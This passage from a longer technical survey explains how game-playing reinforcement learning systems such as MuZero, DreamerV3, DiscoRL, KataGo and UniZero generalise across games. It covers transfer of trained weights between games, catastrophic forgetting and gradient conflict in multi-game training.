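A discount of 0.997 means that a point scored one step later counts for 0.3% less, so a point 231 steps away counts for about half. For the cross-entropy loss, the researchers compress large scores to fit between −300 and 300, then represent each value as probabilities over the whole numbers in that range. A value of 3.7, for instance, becomes a probability of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4. They found this loss more stable than squared error when the size of the rewards varied.

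Some of these differences only save computing time. The search can use fewer simulations in Atari because there are at most 18 actions to compare, and the trained networks gained little from more than about 100 simulations. Other differences, such as the value target, depend on when each kind of game gives rewards. The 100-board history used for chess builds in a small amount of knowledge about the game. Chess is drawn after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, and MuZero cannot predict that draw from only eight positions.

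Whether this is still one algorithm depends on how we define an algorithm. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to write new learning methods as code, and it treats each distinct update rule, built around a loss function, as a separate algorithm. By that standard, AlphaZero used one algorithm for three games, while MuZero used two, because its losses for board games and Atari differ. That seems too strict for most purposes, since MuZero's search and three learned functions work the same way in both. But MuZero is better described as one algorithm in two configurations than as one unchanged algorithm.

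Within Atari, the paper lists no setting that changes from game to game. This took some work because scores vary so much. MuZero scored 21 points in Pong and about 1.7 million in Atlantis, and the search rule Q + U works only if Q and U are of similar size. The researchers could have entered the maximum score for each game, but they rejected this as game-specific knowledge. MuZero instead rescales each Q using the lowest and highest values found so far in the search tree:

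(Q − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Values of 200, 500 and 800 become 0, 0.5 and 1, and nobody has to tell the program what a good score is.

With its fixed Atari configuration, MuZero scored below the human tester in six games.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | MuZero | MuZero, % of human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
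| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 15,300 | 22.0 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 57 | −10.6 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 | −100.9 |

In Solaris and Skiing, MuZero did worse than random play. Two earlier programs, Ape-X and R2D2, could play Venture well, scoring 1,813 and 1,971, far above the human tester. MuZero had a higher median score than R2D2 and beat it in 42 of the 57 games, but R2D2 was the better choice in a number of the others.

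### Marcus's objection: how much was built in

The AlphaGo Zero paper described its program as starting *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate, and the AlphaZero preprint used the same phrase. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this was overstated. He writes cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have zero r and k and only a minimal a, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward.

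DeepMind's programmers built a lot into AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. They wrote the tree search, which the programs did not learn, and supplied the rules, the structure of the board and the convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detector at every point of the board. Marcus points out that people also decided to exploit Go's symmetries in AlphaGo Zero and to stop doing so in AlphaZero.

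Marcus also compares these programs with DeepMind's 2015 Atari player, which was closer to a blank slate. It had no rules, no tree search and no game-specific inputs beyond the screen, the score and the joystick. Marcus assumes that it could not have reached top-level Go without changes, and infers that the later programs owe part of their strength to what people built in. He had no experiment to support this assumption. He also suspects that DeepMind tried this and didn't report the failure, but that is a guess. His conclusion is still plausible, because AlphaGo Zero was much weaker without search.

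AlphaZero's built-in parts are arguably few and mostly generic. Silver and colleagues list all its domain knowledge under five headings: board-shaped inputs and outputs, the rules, the use of the rules to encode those inputs and outputs, the typical number of legal moves, and the limit on game length. Tree search is useful in any game where players choose between moves and can work out what follows. Convolution suits Go especially well, because a pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board. It suits chess less well, since a pawn's options depend on its row, yet the same network design worked for both. Encoding moves as a plain list worked almost as well as the carefully structured encoding. MuZero later removed the largest built-in part, the simulator, from the search.

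Marcus is right that AlphaZero is not a blank slate, but an algorithm can have a lot built in and still be general, as long as the built-in parts stay the same from task to task. His own example is people, who he thinks are born with rich machinery and use it to learn many games. His objection is stronger when applied to the rules, which do change from game to game. A person can learn the rules of a new game, but a programmer has to write them into AlphaZero.

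His other lasting point is about how far the results extend. He writes that success at Go, chess and shogi suggests the method may well suffice for two-player games with no chance, no hidden information and a fixed set of separate moves, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. It may fail even for some other games. He notes that DeepStack, a poker program, needed different built-in structures, and he expects that a single system for both Atari and board games would need more machinery than the separate system for either.

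MuZero, which appeared the following year, partly supports this. It used tree search on Atari games and needed a second configuration, but its search worked without being given the rules. Marcus had also thought tree search had little value in Atari. He was nearly right about play, since a trained MuZero did well with a single simulation per move, but search mattered more during training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search-based training with a standard search-free method on Ms. Pac-Man, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

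### Chance, many actions and hidden information

MuZero's dynamics function predicts a single next state for each action, which is a poor fit for a game with dice. Its search also keeps a separate count for every action, which is impossible when actions can take any value in a range, such as the force a robot applies at a joint. DeepMind researchers extended the algorithm to handle each problem.

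*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which splits each step in two. The player's action leads to an intermediate state, and a chance event, such as a roll of the dice, leads from there to the next state. The network learns which chance events are possible and how likely each is, and the search branches on both the player's actions and the chance events. Stochastic MuZero matched or beat the best earlier programs at backgammon and at 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, and it remained superhuman at Go. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero for large action spaces. It draws a limited number of actions from the policy and searches only among those. The paper tested it on Go and on simulated robots.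 Like MuZero, both variants train a separate network for each task.

Hidden information is harder for this kind of search to handle. A chess position has the same value however the players reached it, but the value of a poker hand depends on what the opponent can infer from the betting, and so on how the player would have bet with other hands. A player who bets only with strong cards reveals their strength by betting, so a good strategy has to mix its actions at random in the right proportions.

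*Student of Games* (2021) combines guided search and self-play with the game-theoretic reasoning used in earlier poker programs. The algorithm, which has the same name, plays chess, Go, heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a player whose position is usually hidden. It beat the strongest openly available program at this form of poker and the best existing program at Scotland Yard. In chess and Go the paper claims "strong performance", a weaker result than AlphaZero's victories over champion programs. The paper also proves that, in games with and without hidden information, the algorithm's play approaches perfection as computing power and network capacity increase. The proof does not establish how strong the program is with the resources of a real training run. The paper claims generality for the algorithm, not for a single network that plays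 all four games.

### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

Changing the settings for each family of tasks takes time and expertise. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) designed the third version of the Dreamer algorithm, DreamerV3, to avoid this, and describe it in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. DreamerV3 trains three networks: a world model that predicts what follows from an action, a critic that estimates how much reward a situation will lead to, and an actor that chooses the actions. The actor learns from sequences of up to 16 steps that the world model generates. During play, it picks each action directly, without a tree search.

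As with MuZero on Atari, the main obstacle was scale. A network that has to predict rewards of 1 in one task and 10,000 in another would normally need different settings for each. Dreamer passes such numbers through a function that compresses large values of either sign:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

Dreamer compresses rewards, so 1 becomes 0.69, 10,000 becomes 9.2 and −10,000 becomes −9.2. It also divides total rewards by the range they usually fall in, but only when that range is large, because enlarging very small rewards would amplify noise. Hafner and colleagues removed their techniques one at a time on 14 tasks. Each was critical for some tasks and made little difference to others, which helps explain why earlier algorithms needed retuning for new tasks.

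With one configuration, Dreamer learned more than 150 tasks from eight benchmarks, including Atari, 3D mazes and simulated robots. On Atari, with 200 million frames per game, it scored higher than MuZero. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a staged series of lessons. This requires obtaining 12 items in sequence, from logs to an iron pickaxe to the diamond, and all ten training runs found diamonds.

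For each benchmark, the researchers still set how often the algorithm reuses its past experience, to fit the amount of play the benchmark allows, and how many copies of the game run at once. They also changed the task in Minecraft by making blocks break faster. A player normally breaks a block by holding down a button for up to several hundred time steps. An untrained agent choosing at random among 25 actions would do this for 400 steps in a row with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰.

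Dreamer's algorithm is more general than MuZero's in only one respect, because its eight benchmarks don't include chess, shogi or Go, which MuZero plays. A single Dreamer agent is also no more general than a single MuZero agent. Hafner and colleagues trained separate agents for each task, usually five, and named a single world model for all domains as a goal for future research.

### A learning rule that was itself learned

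In all these systems, people wrote the rule that turns experience into changes to the weights. At Google DeepMind, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) had a program discover the rule. Their method, DiscoRL, uses a second neural network, called the meta-network, which takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and computes the loss that the agent trains on. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first this loss doesn't help the agent learn.

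During discovery, many agents train at the same time, each in its own environment, and all use the same meta-network. The researchers measure how well the agents perform, calculate how a small change to the meta-network's weights would have improved the result, make that change, and repeat. Agents also output some predictions with no assigned meaning, which the meta-network learns to use. Some of these predictions came to signal upcoming events such as large rewards.

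Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, using the 57 Atari games. They tested it on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in 3D worlds. They then added both sets to the training environments and discovered a second rule, Disco103. Both rules also worked in environments outside both training sets, including the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The discovered rules equalled or beat the best human-designed ones on several benchmarks and improved with more varied training environments.

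Oh and colleagues call the test of Disco57 "zero-shot", which could mislead. Nobody adjusted the rule for the new environments, but every agent that used it there began untrained and learned its own task. With η for the weights of the meta-network and the earlier symbols for the rest, the claim is:

∃η ∀g ∈ G ∃θ such that training on g with rule η yields θ, and C(θ, g)

DiscoRL uses one set of weights, η, for every task, but only to train agents. Each game g still needs its own set of weights, θ, with which the agent chooses its actions, as in AlphaZero. DiscoRL therefore automates part of the work of designing a general algorithm but does not reduce the number of training runs.

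Automating the discovery of a learning rule takes a lot of play. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), which repeats the procedure on a smaller scale, Disco57 was at its best after about 34.2 billion steps. GREMLIN used 224.8 million, roughly 150 times fewer, though its agents received short lists of numbers, which are easier to learn from than images. Like DiscoRL, it tests the rule by freezing it and using it to train new agents, here for 4 million steps each.

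*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tests Disco103 on cooperative tasks in which a partner is learning at the same time. The rule was discovered using agents that each had an environment to themselves. In the cooperative tasks, when one agent changes how it plays, its partner's experience changes, and the partner's response then changes the first agent's task. The paper compares Disco103 with a hand-designed algorithm for teams and with OPEN, a method that learns only how large each weight update should be.

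## What a trained network keeps when the game changes

Dreamer and DiscoRL start every new task with an untrained agent, as AlphaZero does. Starting over makes sense if the weights from an earlier game are of little use in the next. Several groups have tested how useful those weights are, on games ranging from slightly altered chess to entirely different board games.

### Nine changes to the rules of chess

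In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used DeepMind's AlphaZero to find out how chess would play under nine small rule changes.

| Variant | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| No-castling | Players can never castle |
| No-castling (10) | Players cannot castle in the first ten moves |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never advance two squares |
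| Stalemate=win | Forcing stalemate wins instead of drawing |
| Torpedo | Pawns can advance two squares from anywhere |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns can advance two squares from their second or third rank |
| Pawn-back | Pawns can also move one square backwards |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can also move one square sideways |
| Self-capture | Players can capture their own pieces |

The researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch for each chess variant, using the same settings and a million training steps of 4,096 positions each. They expected the resulting players to be about equally strong, although they thought further tuning might have improved some of them. The algorithm was general enough to learn each variant without being redesigned, so the team could see how play developed in a new kind of chess without waiting decades for people to explore it.

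Tomašev and colleagues retrained because they wanted the best possible play under each set of rules, and weights from ordinary chess might have biased the result. Their decision does not prove that the ordinary chess network would have failed. With the new rules in the simulator, that network could have played legal games of all nine variants. AlphaZero's output for chess allows a queen-like move from any square, so it already has a place for a pawn that moves sideways or backwards.

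A network trained on ordinary chess would still have misjudged some positions. In one Pawn-one-square game, Black moves a knight to a square where, in ordinary chess, a pawn could attack both of Black's knights by advancing two squares. In this variant the pawn needs two moves, so the knight is safe. Under Stalemate=win, some endgames that the network had learned to value as draws are wins. DeepMind wrote in 2018 that AI systems often fail at slightly modified tasks, but this study avoided the problem by training again after each modification.

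### Why a chess network cannot run on Go

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero's original chess network cannot play Go at all, because the two games' inputs and outputs have different shapes.

The convolutional layers in the middle could cope with this, since they work on a board of any size, but the layers at the two ends could not. In the first layer, each pattern detector, or filter, covers 3 × 3 points and has nine weights for each input plane, which makes 1,071 weights for the 119 planes of chess and 153 for the 17 planes of Go. The fully connected layers near the outputs have a separate weight for every pair of input and output numbers. If such a layer receives two numbers for each point of the board, it needs weights for 128 inputs in chess and 722 in Go, and a chess network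 has none for the other 594. Fujita (2024) points out in *AlphaViT* that, for this reason, AlphaZero's network fails even when only the board size changes.

A fully convolutional network avoids the problem at the output. Its policy output is a grid, with a number for each kind of move at each point. To compute the value, it uses global pooling, which replaces a grid of intermediate numbers with a summary such as their average. A grid of 64 numbers and a grid of 361 both become one number, so the layers after that don't depend on the size of the board.

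Researchers call the input planes and the kinds of move "channels". A channel that marks pawns in one game may have the same position in the list as one that marks captured pieces in another, so researchers have to decide which channels correspond before they can reuse the weights.

### Copying weights from one game to another

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) matched channels automatically in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. They used Ludii, a system with more than 500 built-in board games described in the same formal language. Ludii builds a network's inputs and outputs consistently from these descriptions, so many channels have obvious counterparts in other games. Hex and Gomoku, for example, both have a channel for each player's pieces. Where a game has several types of piece, the researchers matched pieces with the same name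 or, failing that, pieces whose written rules differed least.

Suppose channel i in the old game S matches channel j in the new game T. The method then copies the first-layer weights for every filter k:

Θ_T(k, j) = Θ_S(k, i)

It treats the output channels in much the same way and keeps the layers in between. Input weights with no counterpart start at zero, or at random values if more training follows. If S and T were the same game with its channels in a different order, the copied network would play exactly as before. The matching ignores differences in the games' goals.

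Each network trained through self-play for 20 hours on 8 graphics processors (GPUs) and 80 ordinary processor cores. To measure zero-shot transfer for each pair of games, the researchers copied a network trained on S to T and, without further training, had it play 300 games of T against a network that had trained on T for 20 hours. They then fine-tuned the copied network on T for another 20 hours and repeated the match. All players used tree search with the correct rules of T, so even a player with a useless network made legal moves and could find some immediate wins.

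The table shows some of the results, rounded to whole numbers. A score of 50% means the copied network was as good as the one trained only on the new game.

| Old game → new game | Zero-shot | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Hex 9 × 9 → Hex 19 × 19 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex 19 × 19 → Hex 9 × 9 | 0% | 48% |
| Gomoku 13 × 13 → Gomoku 19 × 19 | 62% | 73% |
| Breakthrough 8 × 8 → Breakthrough 10 × 10 | 77% | 93% |
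| Breakthrough, square board (8 × 8) → hexagonal board (6 × 6) | 0% | 41% |
| Hex 11 × 11 → Misère Hex 11 × 11 | 0% | 98% |
| Gomoku → Connect6 | 37% | 95% |
| Minishogi → Shogi | 97% | 87% |
| Shogi → Minishogi | 0% | 36% |
| Diagonal Hex 13 × 13 → Hex 13 × 13 | 0% | 0% |

Moving to a larger board often worked without any further training, but a network trained on 6 × 6 Breakthrough won none of its games on the 8 × 8 board. Moving to a smaller board usually gave scores below 50%. Part of the explanation is that an opponent trained on the larger board got through less training in its 20 hours, because games there take longer and each evaluation takes more computation. The 100% score in Hex therefore shows that 20 hours on the 9 × 9 board were better preparation for the 19 × 19 board than 20 hours on the 19 × 19 board itself, but it doesn't establish that the 9 × 9 network was good at 19 ×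 19 Hex. Fujita found that transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, learned faster when they started from weights trained on small boards, and that their final play improved too, particularly in Gomoku.

Most zero-shot scores between distinct games were close to 0%. The main exception was Minishogi to Shogi, at 97%. Minishogi is shogi on a 5 × 5 board with fewer types of piece, so much of what a network learns there should still apply on the full board. But the score probably exaggerates how much, because the network trained on Shogi was not hard to beat. A network from Hasami Shogi, a game with only one type of piece and no return of captured pieces to play, also scored 53% against it. The Shogi network was the largest in the set, with 3.2 million weights, and 20 hours may have been too little to train it properly.

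A network that scores 0% zero-shot may also have learned a lot that is useful in the new game. A player wins Hex by connecting two opposite sides of the board, but loses Misère Hex by doing so. The Hex network won no games of Misère Hex at first, as we would expect of a player aiming for the wrong result. After fine-tuning, it won 98%. A likely reason is that recognising connections is just as important in both games, so the network only had to change how it used that information.

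These fine-tuned networks had 40 hours of training in total, and their opponents had 20. The comparison is fair for someone who already has a trained Hex network and wants a Misère Hex player, but it does not test whether 20 hours of Hex followed by 20 of Misère Hex is better than 40 hours of Misère Hex.

Diagonal Hex produced the clearest negative transfer, in which earlier training makes a network play worse than one trained from scratch. It counts diagonal links between cells instead of the ordinary ones counted in Hex. Some transfers succeeded, such as 7 × 7 Diagonal Hex to 13 × 13 Hex, which reached 99% after fine-tuning, but others failed completely. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the rules for connections may differ too much, and that the value output may be badly mismatched because draws are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex.

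Single results from this experiment need some caution. The researchers fine-tuned the networks again after equalising their sizes, but the Diagonal Hex and Hex networks were already the same size, so the second set of results for this pair is in effect a repeat. Transfer from 11 × 11 Diagonal Hex to 11 × 11 Hex scored 6% the first time and 42% the second. Transfer between the 13 × 13 boards scored 0% both times.

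Bad starting weights can be hard to correct in self-play because the network generates its own training games. The researchers tried resetting the final layers before fine-tuning so that the first new games would be more random. In tests on variants of the same game, this made little difference overall.

The journal version of this work, *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (2023), covers a Ludii library that had grown to more than 1,000 games. It argues for testing AI on problems that people can conveniently describe in a formal language, because the description contains information that could make zero-shot transfer possible. A 2024 summary by Soemers and colleagues reports tests on 150 pairs of variants, in both directions, with many successes and some negative transfer. People wrote one set of matching rules for all of Ludii rather than a separate set for each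 pair of games.

Better matching would not prevent every failure. *General Board Game Concepts* (2021), from the group behind Ludii, attributes some failures to differences between the games' goals or best strategies. It proposes using descriptions of games to predict which parts of a network are worth transferring, for example, the policy but not the value.

### One network for many kinds of Go

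A network that receives only the board cannot distinguish Hex from Misère Hex. The same position can be winning in one and losing in the other, much as the same picture required different buttons in the Red and Blue games. Search with the right rules helps near the end of a game, but earlier on, the network's value estimate for such a position must be wrong in at least one of the two games. KataGo, an open-source Go program, avoids this by including the rules in the input.

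*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how KataGo learned from games with randomly chosen conditions. Boards ranged from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19, and for most of the training, half the games used the full-size board. The komi, the points that White receives for moving second, varied around 7. The rules also varied in which repeated positions were illegal and whether players could make moves that removed their own stones. The network received the komi and these rules as extra numbers alongside the board. Its global pooling included an average scaled by the width of the board, because quantities such as the final score depend on its size.

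Wu notes that almost all the major Go programs modelled on AlphaZero worked with only one board size and one set of rules. KataGo handled a range of sizes and rules with one set of weights. After 19 days of training on at most 28 GPUs, it beat ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, on the full-size 19 × 19 board. KataGo's documentation describes it as superhuman at every size from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19. Early in training, up to the level of human professionals, KataGo improved at least as fast on mixed board sizes as on 19 × 19 alone.

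KataGo therefore has single-agent generality over a class of games, although every game in the class is a form of Go. It trained on this variation, so success within this range is not zero-shot transfer. Boards larger than 19 × 19 are a better test of such transfer. The documentation reports that a network from 2020 played at a high level on boards with sides in the 20s and 30s without further training. But according to *Extra Networks*, a later KataGo page of specially trained versions, the official networks start to play nonsensically when the sides reach the 30s. A version from May 2025 wins almost every game against them at those sizes and is hundreds of Elo points stronger in the high 20s. In *Game programs for boards more than 19x19*, its trainer, Friday9i, reports training it for more than a year on boards up to 50 × 50.

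KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* reports that another network, trained for several months on 9 × 9 games alone, became much stronger at that size than the main KataGo networks. The project warns users not to expect it to play well at other sizes, because it will have forgotten how to evaluate them. Fine-tuning may therefore not increase the number of games that one set of weights can play.

### AlphaZero in general game playing

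KataGo's programmer chose in advance which rules could vary. Programmers cannot do this in general game playing, because they do not know which game the program will play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing* (Goldwaser and Thielscher, 2020) adapted AlphaZero to this setting.

Their program translates the written rules into a network of simple logical operations, which computes the legal moves and the next position. The values in this logical network, between 1,000 and 5,000 for the games they tested, become the inputs to a neural network whose layers the program sizes automatically. These inputs replace the board, so the game does not need one. The neural network has separate policy and value outputs for each player, and the value predicts that player's reward rather than who will win. The program can therefore learn games with more than two players, different roles, simultaneous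 moves or cooperation.

Goldwaser and Thielscher compared it with UCT, a tree search that evaluates positions by playing them out at random. Variants of UCT had won most general game playing competitions since 2007. Both programs had two seconds per move.

| Game | Result against UCT |
|---|---|
| Breakthrough, 6 × 6 | Won 49 or 50 games out of 50 after about ten hours of training |
| Connect-4 | Clearly less dominant than in Breakthrough |
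| Pacman, three players | Better overall, strong as the ghosts but less convincing as Pacman |
| Babel, cooperative tower-building | Never did better than UCT |

The researchers had tuned the settings on Connect-4, so the better result in Breakthrough is a good sign for the method. They suggest it did better there because Breakthrough players have about 16 possible moves, compared with fewer than seven in Connect-4, and UCT performs poorly when there are many options. The sample is small, and UCT is a standard benchmark rather than the strongest competition program.

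Each game had its own neural network and training run, so nothing carried over from one game to the next. Training took about 30 hours for three of the games and longer for Connect-4, while competitions typically allow ten minutes between the announcement of the rules and the first move. Goldwaser and Thielscher thought that faster hardware and parallel computing could close much of this gap, and argued that a time limit in one competition should not define the field. Their program extends AlphaZero's algorithm to more kinds of game and does not need a programmer to design a network for each. As they ran it, however, it could not meet a ten-minute limit, whereas UCT can start playing as soon as it has the rules.

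Language models can read the rules of a new game as text, so the shape of the network does not have to change. *GameSmith* (2026) trains a small language model through self-play on computer-generated games and tests it on variants kept out of training. The model won 42.5% of its games against another small model, compared with 33.5% for a version trained on three fixed games. But the two versions already won 39.7% and 26.7% before self-play, so most of GameSmith's advantage came from the earlier stage, in which they learned from examples of play.

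### Legal moves are easier to keep than good ones

In the Ludii experiments, the search supplied the rules of the new game, so it is hard to tell what the network alone had kept. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a chess network with no search and no filter on illegal moves. The network had 270 million weights and learned by imitating the chess program Stockfish, not through self-play, so the results are only partial evidence about AlphaZero.

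| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 100% | 56% | 94% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96% | 23% | 89% |
| Artificial boards with 3 to 15 white knights and extra rooks | 90% | 2% | 14% |

Chess960 shuffles the starting positions of the pieces on the back rows. The network's moves were nearly always legal, although it had seen none of these positions in training. Its choices worsened less than the fall from 56% to 23% suggests, because many opening moves are about equally good, and the top-ten figure fell much less. On the artificial boards, it still moved the pieces correctly but showed almost no skill in choosing moves. In complete games of Chess960, it adapted to some extent but was weaker than programs that search.

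Together with the Ludii and KataGo results, this suggests that a network plays best after changes that leave local patterns and the goal alone. A larger board is the mildest such change, though KataGo has trouble on very large boards. A new arrangement of familiar pieces hurts its play more. If the way of winning changes, the network usually plays badly until it trains again, even when it can reuse most of what it learned, as in Misère Hex. Kasparov would have needed only to hear a new rule before playing. KataGo can do something similar for the few rules its input encodes, but it needs more training for any other rule change.

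## Training one network on many games at once

KataGo's single network learned only forms of Go. The obvious way to get one network that plays chess, shogi and Go, or dozens of Atari games, is to train it on all of them. But a network trained on one game after another loses its skill at the earlier ones. Training on all the games together also causes problems because they share the same weights, so changes that improve play in one game can worsen it in another.

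### Learning games one after another

Gradient descent changes the weights to lower the loss on the current game. That loss doesn't measure performance on earlier games, so training also changes weights the network needs to play them. Researchers call the resulting drop in performance on earlier games catastrophic forgetting.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, measured this forgetting with DQN, DeepMind's 2015 Atari player. They randomly picked ten games from 19 that DQN could learn separately to a human level, then trained one network on the ten in turn, returning to games several times. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the highest possible total was 10. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1, and the agent never learned to play more than one game.

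Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation, makes it costly to change the weights that an earlier game needs. After game A has produced weights θ*, training on game B minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)², summed over all weights i

L_B is the ordinary loss on game B, and λ sets how much game A counts. Fᵢ estimates how important weight i is to game A, roughly by how sharply A's loss would rise if that weight moved. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss if Fᵢ is 10, but 0.0125 if Fᵢ is 0.1. Training on B therefore mostly changes weights that matter little to A.

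With this penalty the agent learned several games, though its total score remained below that of ten separately trained DQNs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues think the estimates of F underestimated how much some weights mattered, because changing weights that seemed irrelevant still hurt an agent's play. The games shared most of the network, but each had its own small set of adjustments in every layer, and a separate module identified which game was on the screen.

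Mixing the games during training avoids forgetting, because every game keeps influencing the weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that a program learning tasks in sequence would have to store and replay old experience, and that the store would grow with the number of tasks. This objection matters less for AlphaZero, which can generate new chess games as needed. Joint training is the natural choice for a fixed list of games, but it has its own difficulty.

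### When two games need opposite changes

A game's gradient lists how fast its loss would rise as each weight increases. Training on one game moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. With several games, training adds their gradients and takes one step against the sum.

Cosine similarity measures how far two gradients agree:

cos(g_A, g_B) = (g_A · g_B) / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖)

The cosine similarity between two games' gradients is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are exactly opposed. When it is negative, the games have a gradient conflict, which means that a small gradient step to improve the network at one game makes it worse at the other.

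Suppose a network has only two weights, and that g_A = (4, 2) and g_B = (−2, 1). The dot product is 4 × (−2) + 2 × 1 = −6. The lengths are √20 and √5, which multiply to 10, so the cosine similarity is −0.6. With a learning rate of 0.01, the losses change by approximately these amounts:

| Gradient used for the step | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A's alone, (4, 2) | −0.20 | +0.06 |
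| B's alone, (−2, 1) | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| Both added, (2, 3) | −0.14 | +0.01 |

In the last row, B gets slightly worse even though the step includes its gradient, because A's gradient is twice as long and outweighs it. If the two gradients had been equally long, a small combined step could not have raised either loss, however sharply they conflicted. A game is therefore most at risk when it conflicts with another game whose gradients are much larger.

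A conflict at one moment in training does not prove the games are incompatible. There may be other weights at which both losses are low, as there are for the Red and Blue games once the picture indicates which game it is. But gradient descent starts from the current weights, and a long run of conflicts can keep it from reaching better ones.

### MuZero and UniZero on eight Atari games

*UniZero* (2024), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and partner institutions, tested joint training with both MuZero and a modified version, also called UniZero. The modified version keeps MuZero's tree search in a learned model but replaces the dynamics function with a transformer that reads several recent hidden states and actions instead of only the latest. The model also learns to predict the next hidden state, which gives it a training signal beyond rewards.

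The researchers trained each program on eight Atari games together, for 400,000 steps of play. The games shared most of the network but had separate output layers, or heads. For comparison, the researchers trained UniZero on each game separately.

| Game | MuZero, joint | UniZero, joint | UniZero, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 590 | 1,003 | 580 |
| Boxing | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Chopper Command | 1,989 | 3,501 | 2,802 |
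| Hero | 1,999 | 3,003 | 2,991 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 999 | 989 | 1,012 |
| Pong | −1 | 19 | 18 |
| Road Runner | 5,803 | 6,300 | 5,503 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 713 | 750 |
| Mean, % of human | 22 | 46 | 32 |
| Median, % of human | 9 | 41 | 17 |

MuZero did poorly, but the comparison did not include a MuZero trained separately on each game, so we cannot tell how much of the shortfall came from sharing a network and how much from the short training. The MuZero tested was also a reimplementation of DeepMind's program with an extra training signal.

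UniZero's joint network beat the separate ones in six of the eight games. The largest relative gains were in Alien and in Boxing, where the scores were tiny. *UniZero* suggests that Alien benefited from Ms. Pac-Man, since both are maze games and the network represented them in overlapping ways. That would be transfer between games, but the joint network was also larger than the separate ones, so some of the gain may be due to its size.

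### How UniZero lost Seaquest

*One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tracked what happened inside UniZero as it trained on the same eight games. Training went smoothly on Pong and Hero, but in Chopper Command and the submarine game Seaquest, scores rose at first and then collapsed.

The collapse coincided with three changes inside the network. More of its neurons became dormant, meaning that their output stayed close to zero whatever the input. The numbers in the hidden state grew uncontrollably. The network's internal representations also became less varied, which Pu and colleagues measured using effective rank. This is 4 when a representation varies equally along four independent directions and 1 when it varies along only one.

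Their explanation starts with gradient conflict. Opposing gradients partly cancel, the easier games dominate the remaining gradient, and the network stops maintaining the features that the harder games need. Once a neuron outputs only zeros, its gradient vanishes and its weights stop changing, so the network gradually loses its plasticity, or ability to learn. The remaining neurons then produce larger outputs to compensate. The measurements fit this account but do not establish the order of events, because these problems all appeared at about the same time.

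Better evidence comes from the remedies they tried:

| Change to UniZero | Result on the eight games |
|---|---|
| Tell the network which game it is playing | Faster start on easy games, little lasting benefit |
| Use a different type of image encoder | No significant difference |
| Hold the hidden state to a fixed scale | No collapse, but weaker final play |
| Adjust the games' gradients to reduce conflict | Mixed results, with each training step about 40% slower |
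| Replace parts of the transformer with specialised sub-networks | Largest and most consistent improvement |

Naming the game helped UniZero little. Atari games rarely look alike, so UniZero could already distinguish them, but it had trouble learning them all with the same weights.

The specialised sub-networks are called experts, and the design is called a mixture of experts. In each transformer layer, eight experts replace one large block of weights. A small part of the network, the router, scores the eight experts for each input and sends the input to the highest-scoring one. A ninth expert processes every input. Training sets the router's weights along with all the others, and nobody assigns games to experts.

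Routing reduces conflict because a game's gradient is zero for the weights of any expert it does not use. In the example with two weights, suppose the router now sends games A and B to different experts, each with two weights. The gradients over all four weights are then (4, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −2, 1). Their dot product is 0, and an update for one game does not change the weights the other uses.

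Pu and colleagues measured conflict by the most opposed pair of games and found less of it in the expert layers than in the ordinary layers these replaced. Most of the remaining conflict was in the ninth expert, which every game uses, and the specialised experts had almost none. Conflict did not clearly fall in the image encoder, which all the games still share. Each game also settled on fewer experts as training went on.

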